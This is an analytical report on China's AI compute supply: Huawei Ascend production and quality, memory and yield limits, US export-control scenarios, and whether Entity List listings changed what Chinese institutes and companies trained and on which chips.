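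Other estimates are lower. Feith cites an Institute for Progress calculation that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, or 1 to 2 per cent of American output. A B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so even the top of that range is less than half of Epoch's figure. McGuire writes that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. That implies Huawei's output is less than 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's today. Epoch's estimate falls to about the same level if limited to chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The estimates of Huawei's share differ by a factor of about eight, but all are small.

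### How good the chips are

The Ascend 950DT is Huawei's closest match for Nvidia's B300, but the size of the gap depends on the task. Lower precision favours the B300, while work that mostly moves data in and out of memory favours the Ascend.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic (H100 = 1) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 times |
| 4-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 2 | 13.5 | 6.75 times |
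| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 | 2 times |

Epoch assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, at which both chips would offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. But in September 2026, two people told Reuters that Huawei's quoted price for the 950DT had risen by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). At that price, a B300 offers nearly twice the bandwidth per dollar and about six times the 4-bit arithmetic.

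Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips through a fast network, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips, but at that size it can't give every pair a fast connection. Performance then depends on whether software can keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders would need to judge this.

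Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) note that Huawei announced a faster schedule in September 2026, but they think it is unlikely to catch up because US controls restrict the equipment that would help it most.

### Processors and memory

SMIC, Huawei's main chip manufacturer, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does with the process it uses for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC also loses many dies to defects. The chance that a die works falls exponentially with its area: yield = *e*^(−*D* × *A*), where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the die's area in square millimetres.

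In an example from Epoch, 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At the same defect rate, about 18 per cent of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, and about 35 per cent of the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. Each wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so Huawei would get more than three times as many working dies per wafer with the 950 as with the 910C. This probably explains why Huawei used less silicon in the 950, even though doing so made the chip slower. By Epoch's conversion, the 950 is equivalent to 0.5 H100s and the older 910C to 0.76.

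SMIC can probably make enough of these dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Ascend needs at most 20,000 wafers a month, while SMIC's advanced capacity is growing from 45,000 at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026. Other customers want some of that capacity, including Huawei's phone business, but Epoch and SemiAnalysis agree that memory is the tighter limit.

CXMT, China's leading memory maker, has started producing small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced high-bandwidth memory, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Increasing production will be difficult. Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's chips work, against about 70 per cent at South Korea's SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report cited by Popa (2026) in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. At a yield of 25 per cent, CXMT needs nearly three times as many wafers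 as SK Hynix to make the same number of working chips. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links the shortage to limits on importing chipmaking equipment.

Huawei's behaviour is stronger evidence of a shortage than any model's estimate. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company put off overseas sales of its AI chips because Chinese demand exceeded supply. In December, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*, it asked prospective buyers of its next chip, the 960DT, to supply their own high-bandwidth memory, which suggests that Huawei didn't have enough.

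The stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory should run out in 2026. Epoch estimates that with only Chinese memory, Huawei would make about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and just under a million in 2028. Huawei's output of these chips would grow eightfold over those two years, while Nvidia's total output would grow about fourfold. Nvidia would then be making 100 times as much as Huawei makes with Chinese memory, down from nearly 200 times. If that ratio kept halving every two years, Huawei would need another 13 years after 2028 to catch up.

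Smuggled memory could help, but probably not enough. Epoch considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times its entire domestic supply of memory in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

These limits, which come mainly from the countrywide controls on memory and chipmaking tools, are the best evidence that American policy has slowed China's chip supply. Chinese memory production is still growing despite the controls, and the shortage gives CXMT a very eager customer.

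### The Rhodium scenarios

The total compute available to Chinese firms also includes imported, smuggled and rented chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares this total with all the AI compute installed in the United States under two scenarios for American policy. In the looser scenario, Washington lets Chinese firms rent chips from large American cloud companies. In the stricter one, Washington polices remote access and smuggling and withdraws permission for H200 exports.

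| US compute as a multiple of Chinese firms' compute | Looser policy | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 | 12 |
| 2030, weak growth in Chinese chip production | 5 | 17 |
| 2030, strong growth in Chinese chip production | 3 | 5 |

If American compute is the same under both policies, strict enforcement leaves Chinese firms with about 40 per cent less compute in 2027 than the looser policy does. By 2030 the reduction is about 70 per cent if Chinese chip production grows weakly and 40 per cent if it grows strongly. Domestic production matters much more under strict enforcement, where strong growth gives Chinese firms more than three times as much compute as weak growth, compared with about 1.7 times under the looser policy.

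Strict enforcement might encourage the strong growth. Suppose Chinese production would grow weakly under the looser policy, but strict enforcement would scare firms and officials into expanding it strongly. The 2030 gap would then be fivefold under either policy. Washington would have gained a few years in which Chinese firms had less compute, but China would have a much larger chip industry. If only part of the growth came from the controls, strict enforcement would still leave a wider gap in 2030 than the looser policy would.

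Epoch's work gives some reason to doubt that the strong case is achievable. Even with a very optimistic eighteenfold increase in Chinese wafers for high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's 2030 output would be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. But the Epoch and Rhodium figures aren't directly comparable, because Epoch counts one company's annual production while Rhodium counts a whole country's accumulated compute.

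Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome falls somewhere between the two scenarios. Chinese production could then grow under the threat of strict controls while smuggling and rentals continued, which would be a poor result for Washington.

### How much of the shortage is money

Chinese companies also have less compute because they spend less. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for them, so the same budget would buy about 38 per cent less. But Chinese companies reportedly spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and by that arithmetic the spending gap reduces their compute more than the sanctions do.

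*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, attributes China's compute shortage to both export controls and limited capital, especially at start-ups. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI equipment and buildings in 2025 alone. But the two causes are hard to separate, because Alibaba might have planned to spend more if it could buy Nvidia's best chips.

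The recent price rises suggest that some Chinese buyers in 2026 had money but couldn't find enough chips. They are weaker evidence of a shortage than they look, because memory became more expensive everywhere. The 60 per cent estimate is the only one of these figures that compares China under sanctions with how it would have done without them.

A compute gap also doesn't translate directly into a lag in models. The AI Futures Project expects a fivefold American advantage in compute to leave China only three to six months behind. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year and that the compute advantage would matter more in the wider economy. The first prediction seems to have overestimated China's progress, since in 2026 Brookings still described China's best models as several months or more behind.

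### What developers say about the shortage

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. The Institute for Progress quotes him in an argument for tighter controls. His claim about money is more credible than it would be from most founders because he had a hedge fund behind him. But he also had good reason to want the ban lifted, and blaming a laboratory's failings on a chip shortage is more flattering than blaming them on its own mistakes.

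In January 2026 Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). That is well above the national gap of five to seven times. Lin was comparing individual laboratories, and the leading American ones have an unusually large share of their country's chips. He may also have been arguing for a bigger budget.

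Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to the American chips it rents in overseas data centres. The Business Times reported this, citing unnamed sources, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), shortly after Washington restricted such rentals. This is a forecast by a company that wants the rule relaxed, so it is weaker evidence than an actual delay would be.

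Huawei, by contrast, has an interest in playing down the shortage because it sells Chinese chips. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive said in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American limits on compute. Since then, Huawei has raised prices, held back exports and asked customers to supply memory, all of which are hard to reconcile with that claim.

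### Running a model and training one

DeepSeek complained about the ban on American chips, but it also runs its models on Chinese ones. Brookings reports that the company optimised its V4 model for Ascend. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for a later model, V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This is domestic substitution, since DeepSeek would once have bought Nvidia chips for the work.

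Running a model is easier than training one because an operator can divide users' requests among many small groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep working. Training a frontier model uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and they must constantly exchange results, so a slow connection or a software fault in one part can delay the rest.

Huawei has designed its 950PR and 950DT chips for different stages of answering a question. The model first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, and the chip must read much of the model from memory again for each piece. The 950PR, with its slower memory, suits the first stage, and the 950DT suits the second. If a chip must read 50 gigabytes for each piece, the 950DT can produce at most 80 pieces a second for a single user and the 950PR at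 most 32.

Training has gone less well. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* had predicted in July 2025 that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training, largely because Chinese software was unstable and poorly documented. They could still train on Chinese chips when they had to, at a higher cost.

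More Chinese developers now seem to be training models on domestic chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs as well as popular models. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible, along with leaked remarks about Huawei's systems attributed to Liang. If Meituan's accelerators were as fast as the 910C, the cluster would have the computing power of about 38,000 H100s, which is plenty. Given DeepSeek's experience, it is less clear whether Meituan could keep all the chips working together, and how much engineering time that would take.

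Epoch is generally sceptical that Huawei will catch up, but it thinks feedback from such users could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest. This is the most convincing way the controls might speed up substitution, because it depends more on users than on extra factories.

### Beijing's refusal to buy

By 2026 the Chinese government was also an obstacle for Chinese buyers. The US government said in July 2025 that it would license Nvidia's H20 again, but Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy it, citing security concerns. The US then approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but no chips had been sold by mid-May 2026, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). President Trump said that China hadn't bought any "because they chose not to".

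An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the roughly 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong alone equal about two-thirds of the compute Huawei will produce in 2026. McGuire estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. Some of the 2026 shortage therefore resulted from Beijing's own choice.

American policy contributed to Beijing's refusal of the H200. Washington had allowed the H20, restricted it and then allowed it again, so Chinese officials had good reason to fear the same would happen with the H200. But Brookings also compares the refusal with Beijing's treatment of Visa and MasterCard in the early 2000s. China kept them out of domestic payments while its own network, UnionPay, improved, even though merchants got worse service. No American embargo prompted that decision, so Beijing might well have protected Huawei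 without one.

Chinese chips probably provide less than half of the compute that Chinese companies use, even though they make up nearly all of what those companies can openly buy at home. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely make up almost half of China's AI compute. Some of the rest comes from Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally in earlier years. Brookings therefore goes too far when it says that American companies now have "exactly zero" share of China's AI chip market, though that may be true of new, legal sales inside the country.

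### What state institutes would have bought anyway

State institutes have less freedom to choose their chips than Alibaba or DeepSeek. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, and Beijing did not publish the order, so outsiders don't know how strictly officials enforce it.

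Such an order would cover most new clusters for laboratories like BAAI and Peng Cheng, and for unlisted ones like Shanghai AI Laboratory. All of them would have to buy Ascend or other Chinese chips, whether or not they were on the Entity List. An institute could still keep its existing Nvidia chips or rent some from a private company, unless its funders objected.

The listings on their own had very little time to affect legal purchases of Nvidia's AI chips. Peng Cheng was at a clear disadvantage for about three months, and BAAI for a few weeks, before the H20 licence requirement of April 2025 applied to unlisted laboratories too. When Washington relaxed its position that summer, Beijing discouraged purchases. Beijing's refusal of the H200 then largely cancelled the advantage unlisted laboratories nominally had in 2026. The listings still made ordinary American servers and instruments harder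 to buy.

If BAAI or Peng Cheng installed Ascend chips after late 2025, its listing is therefore a poor explanation unless unlisted state laboratories kept installing Nvidia chips. An earlier switch would be stronger evidence that the listing mattered, particularly if the institute had ordered American chips and cancelled the order after it was listed. Even then, by September 2026 Huawei was selling everything it could make, so an Ascend chip that went to BAAI would probably otherwise have gone to another Chinese customer.

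## What listed institutes and companies built, and on what hardware

In late 2025, Beijing told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips, so an institute that installs them now may be following that order rather than responding to sanctions. Choices made before the order are better evidence of the sanctions' effect. Peng Cheng Laboratory chose Huawei's hardware while it could still buy Nvidia's best chips, and BAAI trained its most ambitious recent model in the months just after it was listed.

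Researchers rarely publish how much computing a model took to train, but they often give enough detail to estimate it. A language model processes its training data as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) to make a prediction, and about four more to learn from its error. Training compute is therefore roughly *C* = 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens.

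### Peng Cheng Laboratory's early move to Huawei

Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei launched a computer called Cloud Brain II, apparently in late 2019. It ran on Huawei's Ascend accelerators and Kunpeng processors and started at 100 petaflops, with 1,000 planned for the following year, according to Shine's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI*. Washington had put Huawei on the Entity List that year, but the countrywide chip controls came three years later and Peng Cheng's own listing five years later, so the laboratory could have bought American chips for this machine and chose not to.

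Huawei is also based in Shenzhen, so the purchase suited local industrial policy as well as Beijing's wish for self-reliance. American pressure on Huawei may have given Peng Cheng, a state laboratory, another reason to support the company. If so, Huawei's listing, rather than any listing of Peng Cheng itself, encouraged the laboratory to use domestic chips.

In December 2020, Gao (2020), in *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, presented Cloud Brain II as a source of computing for training large models. Four months later, *PanGu-α* (2021) reported training models with up to 200 billion parameters on 2,048 Ascend 910 chips. OpenAI's GPT-3, released less than a year earlier, had 175 billion. Size alone doesn't make a model good, but Chinese developers using Huawei's chips could by then at least attempt the same scale as the leading American laboratory.

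Peng Cheng Laboratory (鹏城实验室) then developed Pengcheng Mind from PanGu-α. It reports that the larger version has 201 billion parameters and was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. According to its settings, the laboratory trained 48 copies of the model in parallel, divided each copy into 18 stages and spread each stage over 4 chips, for a total of 3,456 Ascend 910As. It also saved the finished model in 3,456 pieces, which matches that total.

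Pengcheng Mind is a clear case of an institute doing serious training on Chinese chips, and it almost certainly predates the January 2025 listing. Attributing all of Peng Cheng's current Ascend chips to the Entity List would therefore be a mistake, as it would be with the Jinan and Wuxi supercomputers.

### Training on old Ascend chips

Some researchers connected with the laboratory were still using the same type of chip almost a year after the laboratory was listed. *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, December 2025) describes training a 2-billion-parameter model on Ascend 910As. Most of the team were at Tsinghua University, and several were at Peng Cheng. They compare the 910A to Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017.

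Their main hardware problem was the chip's number format. The 910A gets its speed from a 16-bit format called FP16, which can't hold any number above 65,504. In a trial with a slightly larger model, some internal values passed 10,000 after a trillion tokens and were still growing. A model learns through small corrections, which training software normally multiplies by a scaling factor so that they aren't too small for the format. When other values get close to the upper limit, the software lowers that factor, many of the corrections round to zero, and the model learns badly or training fails.

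Luo and colleagues fixed this by changing the model's design to keep its internal values small. Newer chips mostly avoid the problem by using bfloat16, another 16-bit format that gives up some precision for a much wider range. An institute that owns thousands of working Ascend chips can therefore still lose research time because the chips are old.

The finished model came close to Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and Meta's Llama 3.2-3B, both more than a year old by then. Hardware only partly explains this lag. The researchers used only public data so that others could reproduce the work, and they point out that academic groups can't afford the tens of trillions of tokens that companies use. The project was also small and university-led, so it doesn't show what Peng Cheng can do with its best machine.

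That machine will soon be Cloud Brain III, with a planned capacity of 16,000 petaflops. It was in final testing at the end of June 2026 and due to enter full service within the year, according to ITBear's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”登顶IO500全球榜单 刷新世界纪录引领智算新阶段* (2026). Huawei (2026), which supplied the storage, announced that Cloud Brain III had just taken first place on the IO500 list with a score 2.8 times the previous record. But the IO500 measures how fast a system reads and writes stored data, so a system with a modest number of AI chips could still score high.

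If the 16,000 petaflops refer to 16-bit arithmetic, Cloud Brain III will have the peak speed of about 16,000 H100s. ITBear describes it as the largest single system in China, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger has about five times as much computing power. If Cloud Brain II reached 1,000 petaflops on schedule in 2020, Peng Cheng's largest machine has grown sixteenfold in six years, or about 60 per cent a year. That is slower than the annual doubling Epoch AI expects in Nvidia's output over the next two years. Most of this slower growth happened before Peng Cheng was listed, so the listing can't be the main cause.

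### BAAI before and after March 2025

BAAI is best known for multimodal models, which work with images and video as well as text. Its 2023 model, Emu2, had 37 billion parameters and used one of Meta's language models as its core. Emu3, released in September 2024, had 8 billion parameters and was trained from scratch. In October 2025, seven months after the listing, BAAI released Emu3.5, which has 34 billion parameters.

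BAAI trained Emu3.5 on 13.8 trillion tokens, a large part of them from 63 million videos with about 790 years of footage, according to *Emu3.5* (2025). The model converts words and pictures into tokens and learns to predict the next one. In BAAI's tests, it matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, then about two months old, at creating and editing pictures, and beat it on tasks that mix text and images. That puts BAAI near the front in one field, but not in general reasoning or coding, where large laboratories compete most.

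Training Emu3.5 took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 1.5 times as many as Pengcheng Mind. BAAI built the model from Qwen3, which Alibaba released at the end of April 2025, so unless Alibaba shared Qwen3 early, BAAI did all of this training after its listing.

Training Emu3.5 on a single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would take about 79,000 days. To finish in the six months between the releases of Qwen3 and Emu3.5, BAAI needed at least 440 H100s, or about 1,400 of Nvidia's older A800s. That is a small cluster by company standards, but BAAI clearly had access to enough good hardware for a substantial training run after Washington had cut it off from new American chips.

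This is decent evidence that the listing did not quickly stop BAAI's work, but poor evidence about its longer-term effect, since BAAI kept the chips it already owned. Starting from Qwen3 also meant that BAAI didn't have to teach a model language from scratch. Emu2 used the same kind of shortcut well before the listing, so building on Qwen3 isn't a sign of new hardship.

BAAI's researchers name the software they used for the main training run, but not the chips. Outsiders can sometimes work out the hardware from published code. Gupta, Walker and Reddie did this for the internet company Tencent in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024). Tencent's code used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips. It also used the bfloat16 number format, which ruled out Nvidia chips older than the A100 generation, and a type of direct connection that Nvidia allows only on data-centre models. Together, these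 details left a short list of possible chips.

The same method would work less well on Emu3.5, because BAAI's software supports many kinds of chip. BAAI's silence about the hardware is weak evidence that it used Nvidia chips. Laboratories that train on Chinese hardware usually advertise it, and a sanctioned institute has a reason not to discuss American chips, even ones it bought legally years ago.

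BAAI's robotics work is weak evidence for the same conclusion. *RoboOS* (May 2025) describes a system for coordinating several kinds of robot and reports its speed on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. BAAI was therefore still using American hardware two months after its listing, but a test on one gaming card doesn't show what hardware is in the clusters it uses to train large models.

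### FlagOS and the cost of changing chips

BAAI probably helps Chinese chipmakers more through its software than through its purchases. It makes FlagOS, a set of open tools for running the same model on different makers' chips. One of these tools, FlagScale, divides a large training job among many chips, and BAAI used it for Emu3.5.

Such tools reduce the code needed to support many kinds of chip. If a model relies on 200 basic operations and its developers want to use ten kinds of chip, writing each operation separately for each chip takes 2,000 pieces of code. If they instead write each operation once in a common language, and each chipmaker provides a translator for its own hardware, the total falls to 200 operations and ten translators. The common version will often run slower than code tuned for one chip, but it lets a small laboratory get started.

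*MindVL* (2025) reports that simple conversions of CUDA software for Ascend chips are expensive and run more slowly. Its model was trained instead with a separate framework built for Ascend. That approach works with enough engineers. Huawei trained a model of nearly a trillion parameters on its own chips, described in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), around the time DeepSeek was struggling to train on Ascend even with Huawei's help.

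If such conversions take little work with FlagOS, every Chinese laboratory that uses it will find it easier to leave Nvidia. This is the strongest way that sanctions on BAAI in particular could speed up the switch to domestic chips. But BAAI was working on FlagScale well before March 2025. FlagOS also does not favour Huawei, since a laboratory could use it to move to one of Huawei's Chinese competitors, or back to Nvidia if Washington and Beijing allowed it.

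Shanghai AI Laboratory, which doesn't appear in the 2025 listing rules, has built similar software called DeepLink. It supports training on a mixture of Chinese chips and answering users' requests on a cluster built entirely from Huawei's Ascend hardware, according to *Safactory* (2026). Automatic tuning raised the cluster's output by 50 per cent in typical cases. The countrywide controls and Beijing's instructions apparently gave the laboratory enough reason to build such tools without a listing of its own.

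### The Academy's models on Chinese chips

The Chinese Academy of Sciences offers the best-documented case of an institute using chips from a company other than Huawei. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained two language models on hundreds of C550 chips from MetaX, a Chinese GPU maker. Most of the team work at the Academy's Institute of Automation. The smaller model has 7 billion parameters, and the larger has 76 billion and uses about 12 billion of them for each token.

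The MetaX cluster ran stably for weeks and put 23.4 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed to useful work, compared with 25.8 per cent on Nvidia's A800. This is a good result for MetaX because software trouble didn't waste much more of its chips' capacity than of Nvidia's. But each percentage is relative to that chip's own peak speed, so the comparison doesn't show which chip trained the model faster.

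Pan and colleagues built their models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rather than training them from scratch. They changed its internal design to process long texts with less computation and trained it on another 150 billion tokens, around 2 per cent of what a comparable new model would normally need. This training took about 1.1 × 10²² operations for the 76-billion-parameter version, or 1/250 of the amount for Emu3.5. The project is solid evidence that researchers can adapt a model on MetaX chips, but much weaker evidence that they could create a leading one on them.

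Two of the researchers came from MetaX, so the institute had expert help that an ordinary customer might not get. The follow-up, *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), aims for models that run efficiently on several hardware platforms, which would be useful to an institute that can't be sure which chips it can buy next year.

The Academy also builds models for scientists, such as Panshi, which interprets data and makes predictions across scientific fields. Several of its institutes released the second version at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to *AI“大脑”上新！国产人工智能开启实用“能办事”时代* (2026) by China's state broadcaster, 央视新闻. Because Panshi is built for scientific work, it is hard to rank against general chatbots.

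### Comparing listed and unlisted institutes

All these laboratories face the countrywide chip controls. If a listing adds a serious burden, the listed institutes should have less compute than the others or should have moved to Chinese chips sooner.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most useful comparison with BAAI. In July 2025, it released Intern-S1, a large model for scientific work that uses 28 billion parameters for each token. Like BAAI, the laboratory started with Alibaba's Qwen3, which it then trained on another 5 trillion tokens.

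| Model | Released | Developer | Listed when it trained the model? | Built from | Estimated further training (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 | July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | No known listing | Qwen3 | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| SpikingBrain-76B | September 2025 | Institute of Automation and others | No known listing | Qwen2.5 | 1.1 × 10²² |
| Emu3.5 | October 2025 | BAAI | Yes | Qwen3 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |

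BAAI used about three times as much compute on Emu3.5 as Shanghai AI Laboratory used on this stage of Intern-S1. Institutes' use of Chinese chips doesn't match their listing status either. The Institute of Automation, which has no known listing, trained on MetaX chips, and Peng Cheng moved to Ascend years before it was listed. BAAI had the strongest new reason to switch in 2025, but it hasn't shown that Emu3.5 ran on Chinese hardware.

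On this rough test, a listing adds little in its first months, but the test could easily miss a moderate effect. It compares single projects, and a laboratory may put most of its chips into one model or spread them over ten. Video also takes far more tokens than text, so BAAI's high total partly reflects its choice to work on video. BAAI may have lost a third of its compute to the listing and still ranked ahead in this comparison.

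The unlisted group is also a poor control. One SpikingBrain researcher gave BAAI as a second affiliation, so people and ideas move between the groups. Foreign partners may be wary of unlisted laboratories, as they seem to have been of unlisted companies. The main comparison also depends on Shanghai AI Laboratory really being unlisted.

Zhejiang Lab built its best-known model, GeoGPT, by adapting open models from Meta and Alibaba for earth scientists. A laboratory can do that with far fewer chips than BAAI needed for Emu3.5, so the lab's work adds little evidence on whether sanctions slow listed institutes or speed their switch to domestic chips.

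Changes in what institutes study would be easier to detect than changes in their compute, but they too seem to be nationwide. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers put relatively more effort into methods that save computing, such as compressing models and adjusting only a small part of them. SpikingBrain fits that pattern. Such methods were also becoming more valuable everywhere as models grew, so the controls may explain only part of the shift.

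Jin and colleagues also counted how often programmers made their own copies of public language-model code. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project linked to China and by 0.012 per project linked to the US. The difference is statistically interesting but small, at about one extra copy per project every eight weeks. The announcements also concerned national policies, not decisions about individual laboratories.

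### Zhipu before and after its listing

Zhipu, a private company that now also calls itself Z.ai, develops the GLM family of language models. BIS listed it in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military through advanced AI research. BusinessWorld reported that the company said the accusation had no factual basis and that the listing wouldn't substantially affect its business, because it had mastered the core technology itself. Zhipu had reason to say this whether or not it was true, because it had customers and investors to reassure.

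Zhipu had already tried Huawei's chips when it worked with Tsinghua University on CodeGeeX, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code. According to *CodeGeeX* (2023), the team used 1,536 Ascend 910s for two months and ran into "numerous unknown technical and engineering challenges", because Huawei's chips and software were newer than Nvidia's.

The team trained on 850 billion tokens. By combining small operations and making other adjustments, it raised the cluster's speed from 24.2 billion tokens a day to 54.3 billion. The whole run would have taken 35 days at the lower speed and 16 at the higher, so much of the two months must have gone on something other than steady training, such as interruptions, tests and repairs.

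An Nvidia cluster would also have had interruptions, so Huawei's chips didn't cause all the lost time. Huawei's software has also improved since. But Zhipu's engineers had this experience with Ascend more than two years before the listing, which must have made the chips less daunting when they needed them again.

In July 2025, six months after the listing, Zhipu released GLM-4.5, which ranked third among the models Zhipu tested, including the leading American ones. The company trained it on 23 trillion tokens, with 32 billion parameters active for each token. This took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations, but it is unclear which chips Zhipu used. In January 2026 Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it says it trained entirely on Huawei hardware.

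So Zhipu, though listed, stayed near the front of Chinese AI and moved some of its training to domestic chips. That is more consistent with sanctions speeding the switch than with sanctions crippling their targets. But the first model it trained entirely on Ascend was a smaller, specialised one, which suggests that it wasn't yet ready to risk its most important model on those chips. And GLM-4.5, like Emu3.5, came out too soon after the listing to show the sanctions' longer-term effect.

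### iFlytek and Sugon, six years on

iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that has since moved into language models, has been on the Entity List since October 2019. Its long exposure makes it a better test than Zhipu. One of its responses was to rent. The *Financial Times* found that iFlytek and SenseTime, another listed company, had used Nvidia A100s through a Chinese cloud provider called AI-Galaxy, as Gupta and colleagues recount.

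Denying a company foreign chips doesn't necessarily lead it straight to domestic ones. iFlytek couldn't easily buy A100s, but it could rent them from somebody who had them. As long as renting was possible, part of its demand still went to Nvidia hardware, and Huawei gained less than a simple substitution argument implies.

In October 2023, four years after the listing and a year after the countrywide controls began, iFlytek and Huawei announced a large Ascend cluster for training iFlytek's Spark models. The timing suggests that the countrywide controls mattered more than the listing, although iFlytek had only recently begun to train large language models, so it hadn't needed such a cluster before. The listing may have made the company look for alternatives, and the countrywide controls may have left it with fewer of them.

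The computer maker Sugon had relied on chips derived from AMD's designs when BIS listed it in 2019. By July 2026 it had completed the Sugon 8000, which 央视新闻 called the first AI cluster in China with 100,000 domestic chips. More than 70 applications can use about 10,000 of the chips at once.

Li Bin of Sugon gave a more sober account to 中国证券报 (2026), a Chinese financial newspaper. He said no large model could yet run across all 100,000 chips, and that using that many would hardly improve a model's performance. Leading Chinese developers had completed full training runs on roughly 10,000 chips. Because Li was promoting the system, his admission is more believable.

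Li said that the Sugon 8000 cluster could handle 5 to 10 per cent of China's current demand if Sugon used all of it to answer users' requests. But a laboratory training one very large model gets much less from it than one would expect from the number of chips, at least until engineers improve the software. Sugon plans a second cluster of the same size with a Beijing institute for AI in science.

### Have state institutes fallen behind private laboratories?

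The listed institutes have clearly fallen behind in general language models. In 2021 Huawei and Peng Cheng were building models at the scale of GPT-3. By 2025 BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Institute of Automation were all building on Alibaba's models. At the July 2026 conference where the Academy presented Panshi 2.0, the main attraction among the new models was Kimi K3, from the private company Moonshot. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and CCTV News (央视新闻) reported that its overall ability was close to that of the leading closed models.

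If listings were the main cause, unlisted institutes should have kept up with companies like Moonshot, and Zhipu should have dropped back. Neither happened.

| | On the Entity List | No known listing |
|---|---|---|
| State institutes | BAAI: multimodal models, robotics and shared software. Peng Cheng: computing facilities and a large Ascend-trained model | Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Academy: mainly science models and adaptations of Qwen |
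| Private companies | Zhipu: GLM-4.5, among the leading open models of mid-2025 | Moonshot: Kimi K3, the largest open model when it appeared |

A laboratory's ownership predicts its position in general language models much better than whether the US government has listed it, though there are too few laboratories to be sure.

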